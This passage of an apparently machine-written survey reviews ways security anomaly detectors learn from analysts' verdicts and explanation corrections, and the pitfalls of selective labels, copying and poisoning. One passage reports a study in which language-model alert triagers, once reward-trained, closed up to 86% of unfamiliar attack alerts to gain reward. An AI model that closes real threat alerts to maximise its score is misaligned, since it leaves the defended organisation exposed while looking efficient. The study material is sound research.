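The pace of work is also a serious constraint. At 20 a week, the 98 definite verdicts would take about five weeks. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019), which develops a related method for batches, treats 3,000 verdicts as a reasonable number to collect for large datasets, which would have taken Microsoft's analyst almost three years at that pace.

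### AI²: a second model trained on the verdicts

Another way to avoid narrow learning is to leave the anomaly detector alone and train a separate model on the verdicts. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI 2* (2016), built such a system at MIT and the security company PatternEx. Each day, AI² goes through four steps:

1. Three anomaly detectors score every user's activity. The software converts their scores to a common scale and averages them.
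2. A random forest, trained on all past verdicts, scores the same users by how much they resemble known attackers.
3. The analyst receives a fixed number of cases, half from the top of each ranking.
4. The software adds the new verdicts to its collection and retrains both parts for the next day.

The half that comes from the anomaly detectors is always reserved for finding unfamiliar attacks. In Microsoft's third batch, a similar rule would have reserved about ten of the cases for events ranked by the original forest.

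The second model can also find attacks that don't look unusual. Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Infosec*, gives the example of a computer that opened thousands of tiny connections to random addresses. The traffic was malicious but had a low anomaly score. After an analyst tagged ten such events, a model trained on them found 27 more in past data, also with low anomaly scores. An analyst who reviewed only the most unusual events would have missed the first ten, so the example depends on someone finding them another way.

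The team tested AI² on three months of logs from an online platform, which held 3.6 billion lines and 318 reported attacks that could be linked to individual users. It simulated an analyst who reviewed 100 cases a day for 12 weeks, or about 8,400 cases. The anomaly detectors alone found 42 attacks. AI² found 143, or 211 when it started with 28 days of older labels. The analyst therefore found one attack for every 200 cases without feedback and one for every 59 with feedback but no older labels, so more than 98% of reviews still found no attack in the latter case.

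These totals are much lower than the 85% detection rate that made the system famous, which appears in the title of an MIT press release reprinted by AAU, *System Predicts 85 Percent of Attacks Using Human Experts*. The closest figure in the paper is 86.8%, which covers only the twelfth week, with 200 reviews a day. Over the whole period, with 100 reviews a day and no labels at the start, the system found 45% of the attacks.

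The comparison in that twelfth week also makes AI² look somewhat better than it should. At 200 reviews a day, the anomaly detectors alone caught 7.9% of attacks, and the paper gives a false alarm rate of 4.4% for the same workload, which implies that the test ranked about 4,500 users a day. Picking 200 of those users at random would catch about 4.4% of the attackers. The anomaly detectors were therefore less than twice as good as chance, so AI²'s tenfold improvement over them reflects their weakness as much as the value of feedback.

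### Adjusting a detector from the outside

Many organisations buy their detector and can't change its weights at all. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improve black-box sequential anomaly detector relevancy with limited user feedback*, need only its scores. Their software takes the high-scoring moments in a stream of measurements, compresses the readings that led up to each one into a short list of numbers, and sorts these into at most five clusters. Each cluster stands for a type of anomaly. From the verdicts, the software calculates a multiplier for each cluster:

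multiplier = exp((share of relevant verdicts − share of irrelevant verdicts) / share of all anomalies)

In one of the paper's examples, a cluster held 40% of the anomalies, all of the relevant verdicts and 20% of the irrelevant ones. The formula gives a multiplier of about 7.4, but the method caps multipliers, and the paper reports 2.0. Another cluster held 20% of the anomalies, none of the relevant verdicts and 30% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a multiplier of about 0.22. If the detector would have raised 10 alerts from each cluster in the next batch, the overlay raises 20 from the first and 2 from the second. The overlay keeps the detector's order within each cluster.

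After 20 verdicts in this example, the F1 score rose from 27% to 43%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. On real business data, such as order rates and processor load, F1 rose by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points across four detectors. On artificial data, where users cared about sudden drops and ignored sudden rises, the average gain was 5 to 17 points.

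These averages came after five batches of feedback, each with ten relevant and ten irrelevant verdicts drawn from the answer key. A security team rarely has equal numbers of each. If one alert in 100 is a real threat, the team would have to review about 1,000 alerts to collect ten threats. Five clusters are also very coarse for network attacks. A multiplier of 0.22 on a cluster that mixes backup jobs with data theft would suppress both.

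### Several detectors and late verdicts

A team that runs several detectors can give each one a weight and use the verdicts to decide which to trust. Verdicts often arrive days or weeks after the alert, and in the meantime the detectors go on scoring. Dzhamtyrova and Maple (2021), in *Anomaly Detection with Superexperts under Delayed Feedback*, handle this by waiting for a batch of answers, averaging each detector's loss over the batch, and updating once:

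new weight = old weight × exp(−learning rate × average loss)

Suppose two detectors start with weights of 0.5 each, the learning rate is 1, and their average losses on a batch are 0.2 and 1.0. After the weights are updated and rescaled to sum to 1, the better detector has a weight of 0.69 and the other 0.31. After ten such batches, the weaker detector has about 0.03% of the total weight. If attackers then change their methods and it becomes the better detector, its weight will take many batches to recover.

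The remedy is to move a fixed share of each detector's weight to the others after every update. With two detectors and a share of 10%, neither one's weight can fall below 10% of the total. A refinement, Variable-share, takes weight from a detector only when its recent loss is high, so a consistently good detector keeps its weight.

Dzhamtyrova and Maple tested these rules on 58 series of measurements, including server loads and machine temperatures, using the detectors from a public benchmark. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect, when answers arrive after different delays.

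| Rule | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.696 |
| Fixed share of 10% | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.881 |
| Variable share, 10% | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.909 |

The best single detector scored 0.616. Delay worsened the performance of every rule, especially the one without sharing, because its weights had shifted too far towards the detector that had previously performed best.

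The near-perfect scores in the first column are unlikely in threat detection. Anomalies in this benchmark last for many consecutive steps, so an immediate answer about the last step makes the next one easy to predict. The method also receives the true answer for every step, whether or not a detector raised an alert. Security teams mostly have answers only for alerts, so a detector that keeps missing a threat would not lose weight for it.

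A single weight per detector also ignores that a detector may be reliable for office computers and poor for servers. Islam and colleagues use a small neural network to choose the weights separately for each event. It starts by giving every detector a relevance of 0.5 for all events and learns from verdicts where each one goes wrong. Suppose detector A scores an event 0.9 and detector B scores it 0.2. The combined score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. If operators reject several of A's alerts on backup servers, A's relevance there might fall to 0.1, which would lower the combined score for a similar event to 0.19. On other machines it could stay at 0.55. However, the network must learn which events should get the lower relevance, and it may get this wrong when it has only a few verdicts.

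### Retraining without forgetting

When the detector is a neural network, engineers usually retrain it on a mixture of old data and new verdicts. Rathinavel, Muralidhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Irregular Network Activity with Adversarial Learning and Expert Feedback*, do this for wireless networks. Their software scores each event many times with random parts of the neural network switched off. The event's uncertainty is the share of runs that disagree with the majority, so a 60–40 split between anomaly and normal gives 0.4, and a 98–2 split gives 0.02. An expert labels the most uncertain events. Retraining then moves the neural network's internal descriptions of confirmed anomalies closer together and further from those of normal activity. Keeping the original training data in the mixture limits how far a few labels can distort what the neural network has already learned.

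Google has used a similar mixture in daily operation. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a detector for malicious commands, such as those that open a "reverse shell", a connection that gives an attacker control of a machine. Deliberately broad rules first select any command that might be malicious. A small classifier then scores the selected commands based on telltale sequences of words and symbols.

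The classifier starts with 20,000 examples written by a language model, half malicious and half harmless. Software retrains it daily on these examples and the analysts' ticket verdicts. A new verdict enters at a 1:1 ratio with the synthetic data, and its weight falls linearly to zero over 180 days. The software also scales the weights so that malicious and harmless examples have equal total weight. After each retraining, it sets a new threshold to produce a chosen number of tickets a day.

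Fading helps the classifier follow drift, but the verdict on an attack last seen seven months ago no longer contributes anything. The synthetic examples don't fade, so they always contribute information about the techniques they cover. The isolation-forest update has no fading. Once a confirmed threat has lowered a weight, the weight changes again only after a verdict on another event that goes through the same test.

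To measure the effect of feedback, Momeni and colleagues ran a fixed classifier and a daily retrained one on the same year of commands.

| | Fixed | Retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained classifier caught everything that the fixed one did, plus ten more threats, with 77 fewer false alarms. This is stronger evidence than Microsoft's two rounds because it includes a version without feedback and covers a full year. However, it concerns only one type of attack at one company, and the table omits threats that both versions missed.

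In live use, precision generally rose between September 2023 and May 2025 for four kinds of detection. There was no fixed version of the detector to compare with, and the daily threshold changes may account for some of the rise. Google calculated precision over the latest 100 tickets, so the figures also respond slowly to changes. The reverse-shell detector produces only 0.48 tickets a day, so each point on its curve covers about seven months.

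The low ticket count is possible because the system sends analysts only its highest-scoring events. Momeni and colleagues argue that attacks are so rare that each confirmed one still gives the classifier useful training data, so analysts don't need to review borderline cases. Their results support this for precision but can't support it for missed threats, since analysts never see low-scoring events.

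Verdicts can also teach the classifier the wrong label for a command, because an analyst may escalate or close a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered it. Microsoft's unreleased voting feature for incident queues would limit the damage, because each vote changes a weight only slightly. The isolation forest's recommended step has no similar limit, so one mistaken "threat" verdict can reduce thousands of weights to zero.

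## Correcting a model through its explanations

An operator's verdict of "not a threat" means that the score was too high, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. Suppose a detector raises an alert on a backup that runs at 02:00, sends 40 gigabytes and uses a new account. Training on the verdict could reduce the influence of the hour, the volume, the account or any mixture of the three, all of which would fit the verdict equally well. If the operator adds that the hour is irrelevant, far fewer changes fit. The correction can also improve the scores of night-time events unrelated to backups, so the detector can learn more from one case, but a mistaken reason can also do more harm than a mistaken verdict.

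Sometimes labels can't teach a model which rule to use, however many there are. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrates this with 25-pixel coloured pictures. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels at the top middle all differed from one another. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule sorted every picture correctly, so the labels couldn't indicate which one the researchers wanted. A neural network learned the corner rule every time, until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant on about 1,000 pictures and it switched to the other rule. When every training batch included marked pictures, 50 of them were enough to cause the switch.

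A security team has the same problem if all its recorded attacks came from one test laboratory. The detector could separate attacks from benign records perfectly by the laboratory's network addresses, and more verdicts on the same records would not reveal the mistake.

### Penalising the wrong reason

The method of Ross and colleagues works on neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. People fill in a table *A* with a row for each event and a column for each feature, entering 1 where the feature should not matter and 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises

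loss = −Σ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (*A*ₙᵢ × ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

- The first term is for right answers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if event *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities.
- The second term is for right reasons. The derivative measures how fast the log probabilities change when feature *i* of event *n* changes slightly. If *A*ₙᵢ is 1, the square of that slope adds to the loss. If it is 0, the feature adds nothing.
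- The third term keeps the model's parameters, θ, small, which is a standard guard against fitting accidents in the training data.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

In a simple two-class detector that converts a weighted sum into a probability *p* with the usual logistic curve, the slope for a feature with weight *w* is *w*(1 − 2*p*). Suppose the event scores 0.9 and the hour has a weight of 2. The slope is −1.6, and its square is 2.56. At the same score, a weight of 0.5 gives a square of only 0.16, so training pushes strongly toward a smaller weight. If the event scores exactly 0.5, the slope is zero whatever the weight, and the correction has no immediate effect. This matters for a team that asks for reasons mainly on its most uncertain events. A variant that uses only the predicted class avoids this problem, and Ross and colleagues found that it performed about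 as well.

They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. A value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger one made the model no more accurate than chance. Engineers can't choose λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data alone, because those data usually contain the same misleading feature.

Deleting the feature would be simpler, but it would remove the hour from every event. The hour may be irrelevant to backups but important for administrator logins, and *A* has a separate entry for every event, so the hour can be marked irrelevant for backups alone. With a penalty, strong evidence in the data can also outweigh a mistaken mark.

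To test the method, the researchers added a grey square to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same as that of a network trained on ordinary digits. They had placed the squares themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark.

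If nobody knows which feature is misleading, the software can train a model, mark the features that model relied on most, and train another model that has to avoid them. An expert then chooses between the models. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy.

### CAIPI: extra examples in which the feature varies

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, correct a model by adding training examples, which works for any model that learns from examples. Their method, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

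1. The software picks an informative event, predicts its class and explains the prediction with LIME.
2. A person checks both. If the prediction is wrong, they give the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant feature, they mark that feature.
3. For each marked feature, the software makes several copies of the event with the same label but a different value for that feature.
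4. It adds the event and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

Suppose the detector correctly flags a password attack at 02:00, but its explanation lists the hour as the main reason. The software could add five copies of the attack, set at other hours and labelled as threats. The hour then no longer helps separate these examples from harmless ones.

Operators could easily overlook a correct alert raised for the wrong reason, because a correct alert seems to need no comment. In a small questionnaire, Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions three times. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations settled on the correct rule and 12% when they never did. For a false alarm, by contrast, CAIPI asks only for the correct label, so a team that wants to use the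 operator's reason as well would have to extend the method.

On a collection of clothing pictures with squares that gave away the answer, accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training picture. With more copies, accuracy passed the 85% achieved with Ross's penalty. But software made the corrections, without errors, for tens of thousands of pictures. The model must also be able to express the intended rule. On the coloured pictures, corrections barely affected a standard classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but clearly moved one that favours few features towards the intended rule.

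In network data, changing one feature at random can produce events that could never happen, a fault El-Mahmoud and colleagues also found in LIME's altered copies. It can also produce dangerous labels. If an operator marks the destination of a harmless backup as irrelevant, the detector will learn from copies with random destinations that sending 40 gigabytes to any address is harmless.

### Models with parts that people can edit

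Some models can be corrected without retraining because a person can change the relevant part directly. In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. If such a model were additive, a doctor could see asthma's contribution and an engineer could set it to zero. However, the edit would apply to every patient, and if another feature closely tracks asthma, some of the error will remain.

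When a model is too complicated to edit, software can train a simpler one, called a surrogate, to imitate its scores. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) does this for data that arrive continuously. The system combines the scores of four anomaly detectors and learns readable rules that approximate the combined score. Analysts can change the detectors' weights, leave a detector out, dismiss known harmless changes, and edit the rules. The edited rules then make predictions themselves, so edits directly affect alerts.

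The team tried the system on an industrial loom that produced about 260,000 events but only three anomalous episodes. After the first, an expert kept and refined a rule for a very high current combined with a voltage below 85% of its median. After the second, the expert added a rule for a very high current with normal voltage and a distorted waveform. The two rules also covered the third episode, the only test of the rules on a fault they had not been written for.

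The best single detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.977, and the automatic combination of detectors reached 0.995. Two of the other detectors scored 0.116 and 0.076, so they usually ranked faults as more normal than ordinary operation. Risca and colleagues report that the experts' edits reduced background noise and recovered faults that the combination had masked. The 0.995 does not include these edits, and the paper gives no ROC-AUC for the edited version, so their overall benefit is unknown.

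### DeepAID: storing a judged explanation as a rule

An operator's judgement of one explanation can also become a rule for similar alerts. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for neural networks trained only on normal activity. To explain an alert, it searches for a similar event that the network would accept as normal and lists the few features that differ most. A second component, Distiller, stores the list with the operator's judgement, such as "port scan" or "false alarm".

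Distiller divides the range of each feature's difference into 20 intervals, so "far more packets than normal" becomes one of 20 states. It records which states appeared, their order of importance, and which judgement followed. For a new alert, it looks up how often each state led to a given judgement and averages the results, lowering the average if the features appear in an unfamiliar order.

In the paper's example, an analyst labels an alert with three states as "scanning". A second alert shares one of those states, so it matches "scanning" with a strength of one third, whereas an ordinary rule would either match it or not. The analyst then labels the second alert "port scan". The shared state now counts half towards each label, and each alert matches its own label with a strength of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. Analysts can also edit entries in Distiller's tables by hand.

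Han and colleagues tested Distiller on top of Kitsune, a network anomaly detector. They considered human feedback too subjective for a fair comparison, so they used labels from two public datasets in place of experts. The table shows the results after Distiller had stored 200 examples of each of ten kinds of attack. For the last column, they also added rules from ten false alarms.

| | F1 on new examples | Unfamiliar attacks recognised | False alarm rate |
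|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune alone | – | 28% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0% | 75% |
| Small neural network | 0.82 | 0% | 33% |
| Distiller, 5 features per explanation | 0.82 | 52% | 0.02% |
| Distiller, 15 features per explanation | 0.90 | 98% | 2.2% |

With a million harmless events a day, Kitsune alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms, and the shorter explanations would cut that to about 200. The longer explanations are better at telling attacks apart but would leave about 22,000 false alarms, because the same state more often leads to conflicting judgements. The two ordinary classifiers probably did so badly on false alarms because they were trained on few harmless examples. Ten rules can remove nearly all false alarms only if those alarms closely resemble one another, which is less likely in a varied network than in a recorded dataset.

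DeepAID's explanations also helped the team find a fault in Kitsune's code that needed to be fixed, not masked with a rule or retraining. Some false alarms had correlation features with values around 10²⁸, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The code used an approximation that was sometimes very inaccurate. After the team replaced it with the exact calculation, false alarms on one recording fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

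### Feeding corrections to other models

*A Teacher-Student with Human Feedback Model for Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity* (2023), a conference poster, proposes another way to avoid full retraining. Experts use LIME and SHAP to see why a model misjudged certain samples, and their feedback goes into a teacher-student system, in which one model helps train another. The abstract reports significantly better accuracy on real data but gives no figures.

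A language model can use corrections as reference material, without any training. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) describe ANCHOR, a system in which a language model investigates suspicious activity on a computer. The model consults descriptions of what is normal on that computer and a list of high-risk behaviour. They propose adding attacks that analysts confirm to the high-risk list, and false alarms to the descriptions of normal activity.

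When ANCHOR finds an activity suspicious, it looks up each program, file or address involved. If any has no record of normal use, ANCHOR immediately raises the activity to "highly suspicious". If all have records, the language model reconsiders the case using those records. Adding a record for a program involved in a false alarm would therefore replace automatic escalation with a second review, which is safer than silencing the alert.

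Zheng and colleagues did not test this feedback path, but they did find that stored context helped. On one recorded attack, the language model identified 7 of 16 known traces of the attacker without stored context and 14 with the full system. The descriptions of normal interactions brought the largest single gain, but they came from recordings of harmless activity, not from analysts' decisions.

A language model could also turn an operator's written reason into a detection rule. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten people with backgrounds in intrusion detection assessed machine-drafted rules based on descriptions of software flaws. They judged only 37.5% of the rules positively, and more than 70% of the time they would not have deployed a rule without changes. Their average trust in a system that deploys its own rules was 2 out of 5.

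The main complaint was that the rules were too general and would flag ordinary traffic. Other rules had errors, such as monitoring port 22 for a program that uses port 2222. The four most experienced participants were harsher and rejected rules in 11 of 16 assessments. The rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may write better rules. Participants still valued help with drafting and checking. A tool that tests drafts on recorded traffic would catch many overly general rules before a person has to read them.

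### Correcting the store of normal examples

Some anomaly detectors represent normal activity as a collection of examples, which people can extend without retraining the model. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* describes one such detector for images. It divides each image into 784 overlapping patches and bases the score on the patch that differs most from the collection. When a person rejects a false alarm, the software adds that image's patches to the collection, and the change takes effect immediately.

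When the stores were built from full training sets, adding all 784 patches significantly improved results on 4 of 15 kinds of object and surface but significantly worsened them on 4 others. The researchers then added a filter that accepts only patches unlike those already in the store. Results still improved on the same four kinds, and became significantly worse on only one, metal grids. The method helped most when the store was nearly empty. Starting from ten normal pictures, filtered corrections improved results on 12 of the 15 kinds and significantly worsened none.

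The method worked much less well for missed defects. For each one, the software removed the five stored patches nearest to the picture's most unusual patch, but this had almost no effect. In a smaller test, the researchers removed the patches that had kept the score low, and ROC-AUC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, because those patches also kept the scores of normal pictures low. A security team could use a store like this to correct false alarms but would need another method for missed threats.

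### Explanations and plain labels at equal effort

None of these studies tested whether correcting explanations improves a model more than spending the same time on plain verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of operators the same number of hours, having one group record only verdicts and the other also correct explanations, and comparing the two models on new events. In four of the studies, the corrections came from simulated users or dataset labels, and Teso and Kersting's 17 students only answered questions. The experts in the loom study edited rules, but nobody compared their work with labelling or reported how long it took.

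The most favourable figure comes from Ross's coloured pictures. When the researchers marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 with labels alone. At that rate, marking a picture could take 100 times as long as labelling it and still be worthwhile. But the marks nearly revealed the answer, because they ruled out 21 of the 25 pixels. When the researchers marked only the corners as irrelevant, accuracy was lower than with labels alone until there were enough examples, possibly because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

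The study of stored normal pictures compared correcting the detector's errors with labelling the same number of random pictures. On pictures of toothbrushes, about 13 corrections raised ROC-AUC from 0.826 to 0.972, while 13 random labels raised it only to 0.901. Every label was just "normal" or "defect", so the result supports reviewing errors first but is not evidence for collecting reasons.

The time a correction takes depends on the task. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, notes that marking relevant pixels takes more effort than labelling a picture, and recommends asking for it only when labels aren't enough. Teso and Kersting cite older work on text in which people found it easy to point out reasons, sometimes easier than giving labels. In security, the investigation usually takes most of the time. If a verdict takes five minutes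 and adding a reason takes one more, asking for reasons is worthwhile when a case with a reason improves the model at least as much as 1.2 cases with only a verdict.

The accuracy of explanations may be a bigger obstacle than the time they take. The overview warns that errors in explanations can affect a model in several ways, because an explanation carries more information than a label. Moosmann's analysts failed to give a correct reason for most of their correct verdicts. Simulations in which every correction is right leave out this problem.

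### When the explanation is wrong about the model

The operator corrects what the explanation shows, which may not be what the detector uses. If an unfaithful explanation attributes a score to the hour when it depends on the account, setting the detector to ignore the hour will change little. The operator may still believe the problem is solved, especially if the hour disappears from later explanations.

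Ross and colleagues joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that a network could classify the records from either. Accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test data, which showed that the network depended on them. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a person who relied on LIME would have found nothing to correct. The network's gradients did reveal the flower measurements. After training with a penalty on the gradients for those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

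Engineers can test an edit to a model by comparing how its scores respond to a changed input before and after the edit, and this works even if the explanations are wrong. Suppose an operator marks the hour as irrelevant to failed logins. An engineer changes the time of 200 failed-login events from night to midday and finds that the average score falls by 0.30. After editing the model, the engineer should find that the same change barely affects the average score. If the score still falls by 0.28, the edit has failed, whatever the new explanations show.

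The test should change a feature by as much as it varies in real data. Ross's penalty limits the effect of very small changes, so a feature can pass a test that uses them and still shift the score when it changes a lot. The engineer should also vary related features, such as a flag for "office closed", because the detector may now rely on one of those instead. Finally, the engineer should check whether the edit has lowered scores on known attacks.

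The check must use only events that nobody has corrected. In the study of stored normal pictures, results on the reviewed pictures kept improving even for kinds of object where results on new pictures were getting worse. The improvement came partly from the software comparing corrected pictures with copies of themselves.

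## Protecting the model from wrong or hostile feedback

A detector that learns from operators' verdicts also learns from the gaps and mistakes in them, and an attacker who can influence the verdicts can influence the detector. The damage is easy to overlook because the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats can rise while the detector gets worse.

### Verdicts on flagged events only

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares this with verification bias in medicine, where a test's measured accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients receive a definitive examination. In threat detection, the detector selects the cases that people examine.

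Suppose a network suffers 40 data thefts a month. Each month, software retrains the detector on the operators' verdicts and treats every unflagged event as harmless. In the first month the detector flags only half of the thefts. The other 20 are labelled harmless in the training data, so the next version gives thefts lower scores and misses more of them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
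| Password attacks flagged (of 60) | 54 | 57 | 58 |
| Thefts flagged (of 40) | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 126 | 67 | 20 |
| Precision | 37% | 50% | 76% |
| Share of all threats flagged | 74% | 67% | 62% |

Precision doubles and the last row falls, but the team can calculate only precision. Leaving unflagged events out of the training data would avoid pushing thefts down in this way, but the detector would still have no examples of the thefts it misses.

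*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes such a blind spot. Over five months, investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from existing rules and found 71 real cases. They also reviewed 173 alerts from a new model and found 23 real cases, 19 of which were missing from the queue of high- and critical-severity rule alerts. The verdicts on the rules' alerts could not have revealed those 19. The new model presumably has blind spots too, since the team could measure only its precision and number of alerts.

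Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if scores decide which cases people check, a simple estimate can settle on the wrong answer no matter how many cases they check. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) raises a similar concern about insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest scores. Checking unflagged events at random, and weighting the results as in the threshold estimates, avoids this bias.

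Automatic accuracy checks can also fail to count missed attacks. The system in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) measures its accuracy every day on a store of labelled events and retrains on that store if accuracy falls below 90%. An attack that nobody has noticed isn't in the store, so missing it doesn't lower the measured accuracy.

When software blocks activity automatically, the flagged cases are the ones that lack labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a company that blocks a payment as fraud never learns whether it was legitimate. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes withholding a random share of alerts and giving those cases extra weight. A security team could do this only where it can safely let the activity continue, for instance by running a flagged program on an isolated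 machine.

### Correct verdicts that open a gap

Suppose an administrator's tool copies files between machines every night, and operators correctly reject 50 alerts about it. The detector learns to give the tool a low score. If an attacker later uses the same tool, that activity may also get a low score, even though no operator made a mistake.

How far the gap extends depends on how the software generalises. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each new alert with those that analysts have rejected. If the new alert is similar enough to them, the system drops it without showing it to anyone.

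Hand-written exclusions have a similar effect. In the public Sigma collection, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found 559 rules whose exclusions had changed, and 481 of those rules ended up narrower than they began. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique. One rule detects programs that load a Windows backup component, which ransomware also uses just before encrypting files. For three and a half years, the rule has excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders as a placeholder, with a comment asking users to replace it with the specific programs they run.

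In March 2023, many organisations dismissed real alerts about 3CX's desktop phone app. The company had more than 600,000 customers, and hackers whom researchers linked to North Korea had put malicious code into the official app. SentinelOne, which makes detection software, saw a spike in detections from 22 March, and its product blocked the app. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, moderators on 3CX's user forum appeared to blame the alerts on an error by SentinelOne.

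In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said security products had often flagged the app before, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company checked the app on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs. None flagged it, and 3CX took no further action until the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack on 29 March. The clean scan was only weak evidence that the app was safe, because antivirus programs may not recognise new malware.

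Some customers also silenced later alerts. Fortinet, another security vendor, reports that many organisations set "poorly scoped exceptions" for the app. The malware waited seven days after installation before fetching its final stage, so an exception made in the first week could still have been in force when it arrived. Fortinet's product raised the same alert for both the clean and infected versions. An exception for that behaviour alone was safe, but one for everything the app did would also have covered the attack. Elastic warned users of any security product not to make exceptions for alerts about the app injecting code.

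Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell detection software. None of the accounts gives the number of exceptions or links a particular theft to one, but they do show that people dismissed correct alerts for about a week, partly because of earlier false alarms.

Software that judges alerts can also learn to dismiss too many. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on alerts from a simulated company network. They closed about 90% of the false alarms but left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert at all. Canale then trained a small model by rewarding its decisions. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected rewards are

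closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

sending to a person: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever *p*, the probability that the threat is real, is below 40%. If a missed threat is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, however, the cost rule allows the software to close an alert only when *p* is below about 0.5%. On kinds of attack absent from training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before the reward training and 43% to 86% after it, across six runs. Canale considers the rewards a plausible cause but could not confirm this, and a five-fold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

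### Operators who copy the detector

If operators see a score before they decide, some of their verdicts may simply repeat it. Let *d* be the share of cases that the detector gets right, *a* the share that operators get right by themselves, and *c* the share in which they copy the detector. If the two make mistakes independently, the verdicts agree with the detector in this share of cases:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × [*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]

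If the detector is correct in 80% of cases and operators in 85%, they agree in 71% of cases when no operator copies the detector's verdict. If operators copy it in half of the cases, agreement rises to 85.5%, so the detector looks more accurate than it is. The, operators' verdicts fall from 85% to 82.5% correct, and retraining on them reinforces the errors that operators copied.

A team can use blind review to test whether operators are copying the detector. A second operator judges a random sample of cases without seeing the score, the explanation or the first verdict. The screen should also hide other fields that could strongly influence the verdict, such as the alert category that almost reproduced the verdicts in Ghifiardi and Rachman's study. If verdicts match the detector much more often when the score is visible, operators may be copying it.

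However, operators may also be learning something useful from the score. To tell whether the score is informing or misleading them, the sample should include cases with independently known answers, such as staged attacks and confirmed maintenance. Suppose the detector is wrong on 40 of these. If operators make the same mistake 20 times when they see the score and 8 times when they don't, the score probably misled them in about 12 cases.

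*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study from outside security, shows why the design of such tests matters. In it, 51 people judged medical images with and without AI advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the dataset's original labels. The gain was about half as large, from 78.4% to 80.8%, when measured against an independent standard on the 27 unambiguous images. The smaller set of images may explain some of the difference.

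*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports very different results for an automated judge once reviewers could no longer see its output. But the blind reviewers had only brief instructions and their agreement with one another was low (kappa of 0.135), so the difference may not be entirely due to reviewers copying the judge. A security team should give blind reviewers the same instructions as its other reviewers.

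### Deliberate manipulation

Some feedback systems aren't designed to handle hostile input. *REFINE* learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, but its design doesn't cover attackers who exploit its blind spots. Yet if a detector learns from activity that an attacker can produce, the attacker may be able to mislead it without access to it.

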